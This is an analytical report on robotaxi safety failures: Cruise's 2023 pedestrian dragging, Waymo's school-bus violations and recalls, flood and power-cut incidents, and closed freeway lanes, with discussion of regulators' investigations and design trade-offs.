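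A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The system classified the collision as a side impact, so it used a less severe response called an "outermost lane stop", which moves the car out of active traffic to reach a minimal risk condition. The car was already in the outermost lane, with only a bike lane to its right, so it did not need to move. But its map mislabelled the lane's outer edge, so the software rejected the spot as a place to stop. If the system had correctly identified either the side of the impact or the edge of the lane, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

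The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then set off and reached 7.7 mph. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a wide-angle camera on the left side from the impact until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them.

Other sensors also registered her presence. About two seconds into the pullover, the car's traction control activated because her body was resisting the car's movement. Two seconds after that, the left rear wheel's rotation had drifted so far from the others' that the software began to stop the car, attributing the difference to a mechanical fault rather than a trapped person. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. Without that diagnosis, it might have continued for up to 100 feet, according to the Quinn Emanuel report.

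### Keeping a lost person in the model

Cruise's system had different manoeuvres for different kinds of collision, but it did not keep track of a person who might be under the car. The software had followed a pedestrian for over 36 seconds and lost track of her when she was a few metres away. The car then hit something the software presumed to be a person, and the software chose a manoeuvre as though the collision had nothing to do with the pedestrian it had been following.

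In ordinary driving, discarding a track once the sensors lose it is reasonable. Most people who disappear from view have walked behind a parked van or out of range, and a car that kept every track would soon be braking for people who were no longer there. After a collision the same rule is dangerous, because a person who disappears at the front bumper may well be under the car. The sensors have almost no view of that space, so failing to detect someone there is very weak evidence that it is empty.

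Koopman therefore proposes that the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under the car, should be unambiguous before the car moves. The software would have to treat the space beneath the car as unknown until it had evidence that the space was clear. It would also have to keep a pedestrian it had lost track of in the model until it had evidence that she had left. Neither requires recognising a person from a pair of legs, which is hard for a classifier trained mostly on people standing up.

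A remote assistant could have supplied the missing evidence. Cruise's assistants connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, and interview notes record one of them saying that you could "see and hear the bumps". By then the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have waited briefly for their advice.

A car that stays stopped can block an ambulance or be hit from behind, and Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to get its cars moving quickly. Those risks might justify an automatic pullover after a scrape with another car, but they are a poor reason for a car to move after hitting something its software classifies as a presumed person. Exponent and Koopman agree that an alert human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

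### The recall

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had tried to show officials the full video but did not point out the dragging, and that connection problems probably kept some of them from seeing the video properly. It blamed poor leadership and found no evidence of intentional deception, although it did not interview the regulators.

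Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October and announced a recall of 950 software units a week later. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says the defect could arise after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". Based on past driving data and simulations, the company estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove 200 million miles, a total Waymo has already passed, would have 2 to 20 such collisions, though the report calls the crash a "singular incident".

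According to Cruise, the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The company installed it in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before restarting it. The update changed only the collision detection subsystem. The recall did not cover the car's acceleration towards a pedestrian or its failure to account for a crash in the next lane.

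NHTSA had opened its investigation before the recall, to find out whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) describes a review of 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five had ended in a collision, three of them with injuries, and in each of the five the car had tried to avoid the person. The agency closed the case on 14 January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations. The recall dealt with the cars' behaviour after a collision, although the investigation concerned their caution before one, and no Cruise fleet remains in which to check either.

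### The same gap at other companies

In May 2025, an electric scooter rider hit a stationary, empty Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The car then started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that a stopped or very slow car could lose track of a person lying right next to it and drive off. Zoox updated the software in all 270 affected vehicles within two weeks. It said the risk did not arise at higher speeds, partly because a separate system detects impacts and alerts its remote staff.

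That October, a Waymo car in San Francisco ran over a well-known shop cat called KitKat. Mission Local (2025) reported that surveillance video showed the cat under the stationary car for about 25 seconds before the car pulled away. A woman had been crouching in front of the car, trying to coax the cat out. Waymo confirmed to The New York Times that its cars have no sensors underneath, and pointed out that human drivers cannot see the road below them either (*How Kit Kat Was Killed*, 2025).

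Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local (2025) that robotaxis lack "object permanence", the understanding that a hidden object still exists, and she linked the cat's death to the Cruise crash. She also said the cars have no memory, which is too strong, because trackers do keep track of objects through short gaps in detection. But 25 seconds is a long gap, and a driver who had watched the cat go under the car would have had good reason to check. Other experts told the outlet that sensors beneath a car would soon get too dirty to work, which makes it more important for the software to keep track of what went there.

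Waymo handled a collision with a nine-year-old in Santa Monica in January 2026 much as Koopman recommends. The car braked from 17 mph, hit the child and stopped in its lane. A remote assistant called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The child had already got up and walked to the side of the road, so the car did not have to detect whether anyone was underneath it.

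## Stopped school buses: Waymo in Atlanta and Austin, 2025–2026

In 2025 and early 2026, Waymo's cars in Atlanta and Austin repeatedly drove past school buses that were picking up or dropping off children, often after stopping for them first. These failures involved a traffic rule, whereas the software in the Uber and Cruise crashes misjudged a person. Waymo knows of no resulting collisions, but the violations continued after it had updated the software in every car.

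### What a car has to know about a school bus

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from the driver's side (CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). In Texas, the rule applies in both directions unless a median or unpaved strip divides the road. Drivers must wait until the bus moves, its lights go out or its driver signals them to go (Fox 7 Austin's *TxDOT urges drivers to reduce speeds, eliminate distractions near campuses and bus stops*).

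The object class "bus" contains almost none of the information a car needs to respond correctly to a stopped school bus. The software has to tell a school bus from a city bus and read its lights and stop arm, which may be out of view from a side street. It also has to determine whether the road has a median, and keep the car stopped for as long as the signals are active, even if nobody is crossing and other cars are driving past. State rules differ, for example on divided roads. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo whether its cars' approach to school buses varied by location and how the system detected and classified stopped buses.

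The rule for an ordinary stop sign, which is to stop, check that the way is clear and go, does not apply to a stopped school bus. Kris Hafezizadeh, the Austin school district's transport director, says Waymo's cars treated school buses like stop signs, and that some did not stop at all (School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The district's videos, described in NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* (2025), support both claims. They show some cars stopping briefly and then steering around the bus, and others passing the first of its two stop arms, halting abruptly alongside the bus and then passing the second.

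Waymo told reporters that its cars had proceeded cautiously when nobody was in their path. That is a weak defence, because a bus can hide a child who is about to step into the road. The law makes drivers wait so that the child's safety does not depend on the driver seeing them in time. In one November video, a Waymo car stopped while a student crossed in front of it, then accelerated before the student had left the road.

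### From the Atlanta video to the recall

On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo car approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove along its entire left side, passing close to students who were getting off and then passing the extended stop arm. Waymo said the bus had been blocking a driveway its car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign were not visible. This may explain why the car set off, but it then drove past the stop arm.

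NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25013, after media reports of the incident. It judged that similar incidents had likely happened before, because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week. In Austin, school bus cameras had been recording such incidents since the first week of the school year.

| Date | Event | Austin's count since August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens PE25013 | |
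| 29 October | Austin's school district asks Waymo to fix the problem | 12 |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a software fix across its fleet | |
| 20 November | The district demands that Waymo stop driving at school bus hours | 19 |
| 1 December | A Waymo car passes another Austin bus | 20 |
| 10 December | Waymo files recall 25E-084, covering 3,067 vehicles | |
| Mid-January 2026 | | 24 |
| 10 February | | 25 |
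| 6 November | NHTSA opens recall query RQ26006 | |

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the defect to a conflict between two things its cars are designed to do: wait for school buses, and avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. Afterwards, the system sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road.

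Moving out of a bus's way is sensible when the bus is trying to pull out, but dangerous when the bus is loading children. In these cases, the software identified the type of vehicle correctly but misjudged how other traffic should respond to it. Waymo's fix prioritized staying stopped over not impeding other vehicles.

The aim of keeping traffic moving had also contributed to the Cruise car's pullover. Waymo's feature, though, had existed for some time without causing this behaviour until a change to the separate prediction component triggered it. Waymo's pre-release tests evidently missed the interaction. The school calendar may have contributed, because driving recorded in the weeks before an August release would include few buses loading children. The recall report does not explain the gap in testing, but a team could check this possibility by counting loading buses in the test set.

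Waymo's engineers found the problem in October, while analysing a rise in the number of cars passing buses. On 30 October the company decided to release the fix outside its normal schedule. Every affected car already had the new software when Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to issue a recall.

The recall did not account for all the known violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November, while Austin alone had issued 19. Atlanta's schools had reported cases since May (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025)), months before the August release. The defect affected cars that had stopped or were stopping and then proceeded, so it does not obviously explain why others did not stop at all. At least some of the violations therefore had another cause, which correctly repairing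 this defect would not have removed.

### Violations after the fix

Austin ISD complained in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), its letter of 20 November, that five violations had occurred since Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. These violations are weaker evidence against the fix than they appear, because some or all of the cars may have been running the old software. Waymo was still installing the update until 17 November, and the latest violation known at the time of the letter took place on the 14th.

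The violation on 1 December is much stronger evidence. By then every car had the update, and the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute when the Waymo passed it, according to the district's police chief in Fox Business's *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas* (2025).

The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. In effect, this meant asking Waymo to narrow its ODD by time of day. The restriction would have worked whatever the cause of the violations, because a car can check the time far more reliably than it can detect a school bus. It would also have removed the taxis for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours, and some passengers would have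 travelled instead with human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses illegally. Waymo refused, saying its updated software was already better than human drivers in these situations (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

Almost a year later, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to assess whether the remedy was adequate and find out what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents identified during PE25013 had occurred after Waymo completed the fix on 17 November 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and is still open. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that NHTSA closed PE25013 and replaced it with the recall query.

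NHTSA's finding that a majority of incidents came after the fix shows that violations continued, but it doesn't show that the fix had no effect. That share also depends on how long each period lasted and how many buses the cars met. The district counts suggest an improvement. Austin's average fell from 1.5 violations a week before the fix to about one every two weeks between 17 November and 10 February, although school holidays account for part of the fall. Atlanta's total rose from six in mid-November to nine by late January. The two districts counted 25 violations before the fix and nine after it, so NHTSA's majority must include incidents from other places, from later months or from outside the districts' records.

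Waymo said in response to the query that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026" (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). That period includes the summer holidays, but also the first months of a new school year in Austin, where every school bus has cameras. The claim is therefore evidence of progress in Austin, but much weaker evidence for a city whose buses have no cameras, because a car can pass a bus there without anyone issuing a citation. Waymo's own monitoring would be a better measure. The company used it to find the first event it attributed to the defect, which led to no citation.

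### The remote assistant's wrong answer

One of the violations after the fix had a different cause from the one in the recall. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes it. At about 7:55 on the clear, dry morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The road has two through lanes in each direction and no median, so traffic in both directions had to stop.

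An empty Waymo car travelling east in the left through lane was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed in the eastbound lane to the car's right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. A vehicle following the Waymo car also passed the bus.

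The software correctly stopped the car, detected that it might be facing a loading school bus and requested remote assistance. Unlike the Cruise car, which started its pullover without waiting for its remote assistants, this car waited for an answer, but the answer was wrong. The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant answered "No" or what the assistant could see. Strobing lights are dark for part of each cycle, so a still image or a poor video feed could have misled the assistant, but that is speculation.

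The design of the exchange is open to criticism whatever the reason. A wrong "No" sent the car past a bus that was loading children, whereas a wrong "Yes" would usually have caused only a short wait. A single "No" should therefore not be enough to release a car whose own sensors show signs of flashing lights or a stop arm. The software could send the question to a second assistant, or keep the car stopped until its own detections also indicate that the signals are off. The question also combined several judgements. A "No" might mean that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are off, so the software cannot determine which observation to check against its cameras.

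Even very reliable assistants would make such mistakes regularly in a large fleet. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Suppose the cars have 5,000 encounters a week, the software asks about one in every 50, and assistants answer 99% of the questions correctly. The assistants would still give one wrong answer a week on average. A human can fill a gap in the domain model, but the human's errors then become part of the combined system's error rate, so the developer has to measure them as it would a detector's misses.

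The recall changed how the car weighs two behaviours against each other, but the remedy it describes would not have corrected the remote assistant's mistake. Five weeks earlier, in a letter dated 3 December, NHTSA had asked for the criteria that the ADS or remote assistance uses to decide that a car may proceed despite a stopped school bus. The NTSB is still investigating the incident, along with similar ones in Austin.

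### Recording the district's own buses

In early December 2025, Hafezizadeh offered Waymo a car park and some of the district's buses for testing. The session lasted about four hours, with two cars from Waymo and seven district buses from different manufacturers. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Waymo collected data there, apparently to improve how its cars recognise and respond to school bus signals.

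It is unclear whether Waymo trained its networks on these recordings. In Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the company described a joint collection of "various light patterns and conditions" and said it was reviewing what it had learned. Peña told a Senate committee in February that Waymo was working with the district "to incorporate new data into our system", according to Land Line, a trucking magazine. That suggests training, but it could equally mean a new set of tests. In School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*, columnist Jim Harris writes that the session led Waymo to update its software a couple of weeks later.

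None of these accounts includes a measured result, such as how often the software recognised active signals before and after. Hafezizadeh counted "another two or three" violations after the session, and the one on 12 January came about a month later. The recordings might partly explain the later absence of citations, but so might the other changes Waymo made over the same months.

A session like this is a sensible way to fill a gap in the data. It can supply many views of lights and stop arms that a fleet would take a long time to gather in traffic, and buses from different makers add variety. But seven buses in a car park cannot reproduce the whole scene on East Oltorf Street, where the bus was across several lanes and other vehicles kept driving past it. Better recognition would also do little if a car correctly identifies the bus and then moves out of its way.

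### How human drivers compare

Six vehicles passed the bus on 12 January, one of them Waymo's. The drivers of the other five broke the same law, four of them before the Waymo car moved. Harris reports about 8,000 illegal passes of Austin school buses between mid-August and 10 February, 25 of them (0.3%) by Waymo's cars.

Waymo had only slightly more than 100 cars in Austin, however. Harris compares them with the 2.1 million vehicles in the area and calculates that a Waymo car was 65 times as likely as an ordinary vehicle to commit a violation. This comparison ignores how much each vehicle drives. NHTSA estimates that Waymo's fleet of about 2,000 vehicles drives two million miles a week, or about 1,000 miles per car, perhaps four or five times as many as a typical private car. Adjusting for that would reduce the ratio to roughly 15. Even this figure is doubtful, because many of the area's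 vehicles seldom meet one of the district's buses, while Waymo's cars drive in the city all day.

Violations by Waymo's cars and by human drivers should be divided by the number of times each group meets a school bus with active signals. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, but nobody has published comparable figures for both groups. Without those figures, Waymo's claim to outperform human drivers around school buses is unproven, and Harris's ratio is no more reliable. Waymo's much lower overall rate of injury crashes with pedestrians does not settle the question, because a car can be good at avoiding people it detects and still break a rule meant to protect people it cannot see.

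An assistant chief of the district's police told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is a little unfair, because the same software drives every Waymo car and encounters far more stopped school buses than any one person does. But a successful repair to that software also corrects every car at once, so the district was right to expect more from the November update than from a ticket to one driver.

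If a system learns to predict or imitate traffic from representative recordings, its training data will include many drivers passing stopped school buses. There is no evidence that this caused Waymo's violations, but it limits what representative data can achieve, because the predictor must account for drivers who break this rule without the planner learning to break it.

### The child outside the Santa Monica school

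On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in Santa Monica. No school bus was involved, but the collision raises the related question of whether a car should drive differently near a school when children are arriving. NHTSA opened a separate investigation, PE26001 (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026), into whether the car had been cautious enough given the time, the nearby school and the presence of children.

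At about 8:30 in the morning, the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The child got out of the last car in a queue of five and ran into the road between it and the SUV ahead. According to the NTSB, the Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone.

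Waymo said its car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo's model estimated that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. This is good evidence that the car reacted quickly. But the comparison appears to start from the car's actual speed. If so, it cannot show whether a careful driver would already have been going more slowly.

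A small difference in speed would have mattered. Braking at a given force over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, here at least:

17² − 6² = 253

The square of 15 is 225, so a car travelling at 15 mph, the speed limit that ended 40 feet earlier, would have stopped just short of her if it had begun braking equally hard at the same point.

Although the car's software could not have predicted that this particular child would run out, it could have taken into account that the car was outside a school at arrival time, beside a queue of cars from which children were likely to emerge. Driving more slowly in those conditions requires a map, a clock and a rule that lowers the appropriate speed when hidden children are likely. The rule would slow traffic near schools for perhaps an hour a day, and the developer has to decide how far from the school and for how long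 it should apply. The posted limits are only a rough guide, since the risk to a child stepping out between parked cars did not drop when the 15 mph zone ended.

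## Floods, power cuts and roadworks: Waymo, 2025–2026

Besides the rule for school buses, which applies every day, Waymo's cars have had trouble with roads that changed for only a few hours, when rain flooded a street, a power cut put out the traffic signals or a road crew closed a freeway lane. In such cases, a map made in advance can show the permanent road correctly but not its state that day.

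### The map as an expectation

A detailed map helps most when the view is poor. With it, a car can keep to a lane whose markings are hidden under wet leaves, and it can look for a red light in the small part of the image where the signal should be. Live sensor data is meant to override the map when the two disagree, so a line of cones across a mapped lane should close that lane to the car. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) points out how much this requires of the cameras and lidar, which have to recognise displaced cones, temporary barriers and road workers' instructions, and whose readings make sense only in context.

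The amount of evidence needed to override the map depends on how strongly the system expects a normal road. Suppose a stretch of freeway lane is closed on one night in 1,000. Suppose also that the software reports cones at 90% of real closures and, by mistake, at 0.1% of open lanes. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of those two rates:

odds that the lane is closed = (1 / 999) × (0.9 / 0.001) ≈ 0.9

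This is a probability of about 47%. The detector in this example is good, but the probability is still low because closures are so rare. If a schedule of roadworks had already put the probability of a closure that night at 50%, the same report would raise it to 99.9%. Repeated reports add less evidence than they seem to, because the same error often recurs from one camera frame to the next.

A 47% chance of driving into a work zone is still ample reason to slow down and leave the lane. A car can therefore misjudge the state of the road or respond badly to a reasonable estimate, and Waymo's recalls include both errors.

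The simplest mismatch is an object where the map shows open road. Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles in 2025 after a series of minor crashes with barriers and other obstacles in the road, and recalled many more over flooding (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*).

### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car drove on at reduced speed. The flood swept it into Salado Creek, where crews recovered it four days later. The recall report's chronology begins on 20 April, but WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) describes an earlier incident on 4 April, when another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water in the same city.

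The recall covered 3,791 vehicles that, on higher-speed roads, might slow but not stop when they detected a lane that could be impassable. The San Antonio car had enough information to treat the water as a possible hazard. Slowing down is the right response to a shallow puddle, where the danger is losing grip, but a car that slows without stopping will still drive into deep water.

Stopping for all standing water has its own cost. SFist, a San Francisco news site, suggests that the behaviour was probably an over-correction, because earlier Waymo cars had come to a halt in traffic over small puddles. Its evidence is a video posted on Reddit, which shows that the problem existed but not that it led to the later design. The trade-off is real in any case. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep, L the cost of driving into deep water and S the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping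 is the better choice when:

p × L > (1 − p) × S, or p > S / (S + L)

If driving into a flood is 500 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever p exceeds about 0.2%. At that threshold, 500 of every 501 stops would be unnecessary. A well-designed car would therefore annoy other drivers quite often, and a developer that tuned it to reduce complaints could easily set the threshold too high. On a fast road, S is larger because a stopped car may be hit from behind. That might explain why the defect was confined to such roads, though the recall report gives no cause.

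Better information about depth would ease the trade-off. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) warns that water which looks shallow can hide stalled vehicles, washed-out pavement or fast currents. A detailed map could help if it stores the height of the road surface. If the water's edge lies 40 centimetres above the lowest point of the dip ahead, the water at that point is about 40 centimetres deep. This calculation would distinguish most puddles from most floods, but it would fail where the flood had washed away the road.

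Waymo's interim remedy did not change this judgement. On the day of the San Antonio incident, before it had repaired the software, the company narrowed the ODD to exclude conditions with an elevated risk of flooding on higher-speed roads, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA acknowledged the recall, noted that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy, and required an amended report describing one.

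The interim remedy failed nine days later. On the afternoon of 20 May, a weather station in Atlanta recorded 4.27 inches (108 mm) of rain in two hours, and an empty Waymo became trapped in standing water. Waymo told FOX 5 Atlanta (*Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*) that this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning, watch or advisory, and before the company's other triggers took effect. The weather controls depended on the danger being detected in time, and until then the car had only the software that Waymo already knew was defective.

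That car stopped completely, which is normally how an ADS reaches a minimal risk condition. In rising water a stopped car may be in more danger than a moving one, so where it stops matters as much as stopping. A second car behaved worse. AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026) describes a video by Rachael Knudsen, a reporter for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, whose Waymo drove into flooded streets several times before leaving her stranded. Waymo then suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities, but resumed it in some of those cities within days.

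Waymo began carrying passengers in San Antonio again in September, after five months, with a more lasting fix. The company had made its alerts respond faster to changing weather and updated its software to detect floodwater better and adjust the route, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). Rerouting makes false alarms less disruptive, because a detour around a puddle adds a few minutes and blocks nobody. The article gives no figures for how often the new software detects floodwater or mistakes a wet road for it.

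In the next heavy storm, on 18 November, one Waymo blocked a flooded intersection in San Francisco and another was disabled at a second, as The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) reports. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, then paused the service at about 11 a.m. These two incidents don't show that the September update had no effect, because nobody has published how many other cars turned back from water that day. Waymo chose not to rely on the update for the following storm. Five days later, it paused its entire Bay Area service before the rain arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

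### Dark signals across a whole city

The power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco on a Saturday in December 2025 caused a different sort of failure, because the cars could handle almost every junction. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, but it sometimes requests confirmation from remote assistance. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in streets that were already congested.

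Such a queue can form abruptly. Suppose a city has 800 cars and ten remote assistants, who can each answer two requests a minute, or 20 a minute in total. On an ordinary day, each car requests help once every two hours, so the assistants receive about seven requests a minute and are idle most of the time.

Now suppose that a power cut makes each car send a request after every 15 minutes of driving. The fleet at first sends 53 requests a minute, and the queue grows until only 300 cars are still driving and sending 20 requests a minute (300 / 15 = 20). The other 500 wait in the road for an average of 25 minutes each, even though all the requests are easy and are answered correctly.

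| | Ordinary day | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Driving time between a car's requests | 120 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Requests per minute if no car has to wait | 7 | 53 |
| Answers available per minute | 20 | 20 |
| Cars waiting once the queue settles | almost none | 500 |

The calculation leaves out a feedback loop that would make matters worse. Waiting cars block junctions, which creates new situations for other cars to ask about. They may also hold up the police and repair crews who could end the disruption.

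Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A small remote-assistance staff can serve a large fleet as long as cars get into difficulty independently, but a power cut can leave many cars needing help at once. The bias lay in testing cases separately when they could occur together on the road. Even thousands of recorded dark signals, in the right proportions, would not have revealed the problem, because each example would have shown a car coping with its own junction.

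Waymo says it introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, and that they worked well in smaller outages. Both statements are plausible, and together they explain why the weakness remained. The precaution had caused little trouble when the fleet was small, but it began to obstruct traffic as the fleet grew. During the outage, Waymo paused its service and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

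Waymo's lasting fix gives the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This gives the software a better prior when a signal appears dark. The signal may have lost power, or the camera may have failed to register a lit lamp, and on an ordinary day the second explanation is plausible. In a known power cut the first is far more likely, so the cars need human help less often. In the example above, the queue would disappear if each car asked less than once every 40 minutes. The remaining risk is that the software treats a signal that still has power as dark because nearby signals are.

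More assistants would also help, but the example would need 27 instead of ten, and a company cannot easily find 17 more trained people within minutes. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) mentions that at least a hundred self-driving taxis run by Baidu, a Chinese technology company, stopped in traffic in one city in April 2026. Semafor does not give the cause, but so many cars are unlikely to have stopped at once for unrelated reasons.

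During the power cut, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions, so cars had to follow a person instead of the mapped signal. Waymo later filed a recall over manual traffic control too. In May 2026, one of its cars obeyed an officer's signal to stop, but a collision followed after something briefly hid the officer from view. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, before it filed the recall. As with the pedestrian whom Cruise's software lost, the system has to retain something it can no longer detect, in this case an instruction that stays in force until the officer changes it.

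### Closed freeway lanes

Roadworks are a more common reason for a road to differ from its map, and road authorities plan many of them in advance. Waymo's cars still drove into closed freeway lanes in spring 2026, and did so again after a recall.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo's cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix, in six separate events |
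| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software in 3,871 vehicles |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving |
| 1 October – 6 November | Eight more events in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo narrows its ODD to reduce exposure to closures |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed with cones |
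| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo suspends freeway rides nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall for closed lanes, without a software remedy |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the two faults behind the first recall. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the ramp closure signs. In the Bay Area, the software either failed to recognise the work zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The latter would resemble the fault behind the school bus recall, where two sensible aims also conflicted and the software ranked them wrongly. A car that recognises cones may still drive between them if its planner gives more weight to avoiding whatever is in the open lane.

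In May, one of the cars was carrying a couple in San Francisco. Elliot Slade told CBS News that the car sped up despite construction signs, lights and police in the distance (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

The June remedy addressed both faults. The new software recognised work zones better, prioritised them more appropriately over other hazards and slowed the car when it might already be inside one. That last change is especially sensible because it limits the harm from a missed closure. Waymo also improved its identification of planned roadworks, which strengthens the prior as described above, and made remote assistants better able to help a car inside a work zone. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps,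 Recall* that public rides on Bay Area freeways were set to return by the end of July.

Eleven more events followed in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, so the remedy was incomplete. How much it helped is hard to judge by comparing these events with the 13 in April and May. Waymo's fleet had grown to about 4,500 vehicles by November, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the company had widened its Californian service area in August. As with the school buses, nobody has published how many closures the cars encountered.

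The events also came in clusters. Five of those in Phoenix happened on one day and all seven in the Bay Area on another. On 5 November, three cars entered the same closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and three more entered closed lanes four days later. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, just as they all sought confirmation during the same power cut. When a human driver misreads a closure, there is no reason to expect the next driver to do so too. After the first car's error, a fleet operator should close that stretch to all its cars until someone has checked it. To do this, the operator must be able to detect the error within minutes, from the car's own data or from a remote assistant.

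On 6 November, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow all the lanes behind them. No cones or signs mark such a closure. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* says the car briefly moved onto the hard shoulder before officers also blocked the shoulder. Overtaking slower vehicles is normal on a freeway, so the software had to recognise that these vehicles were deliberately holding traffic back.

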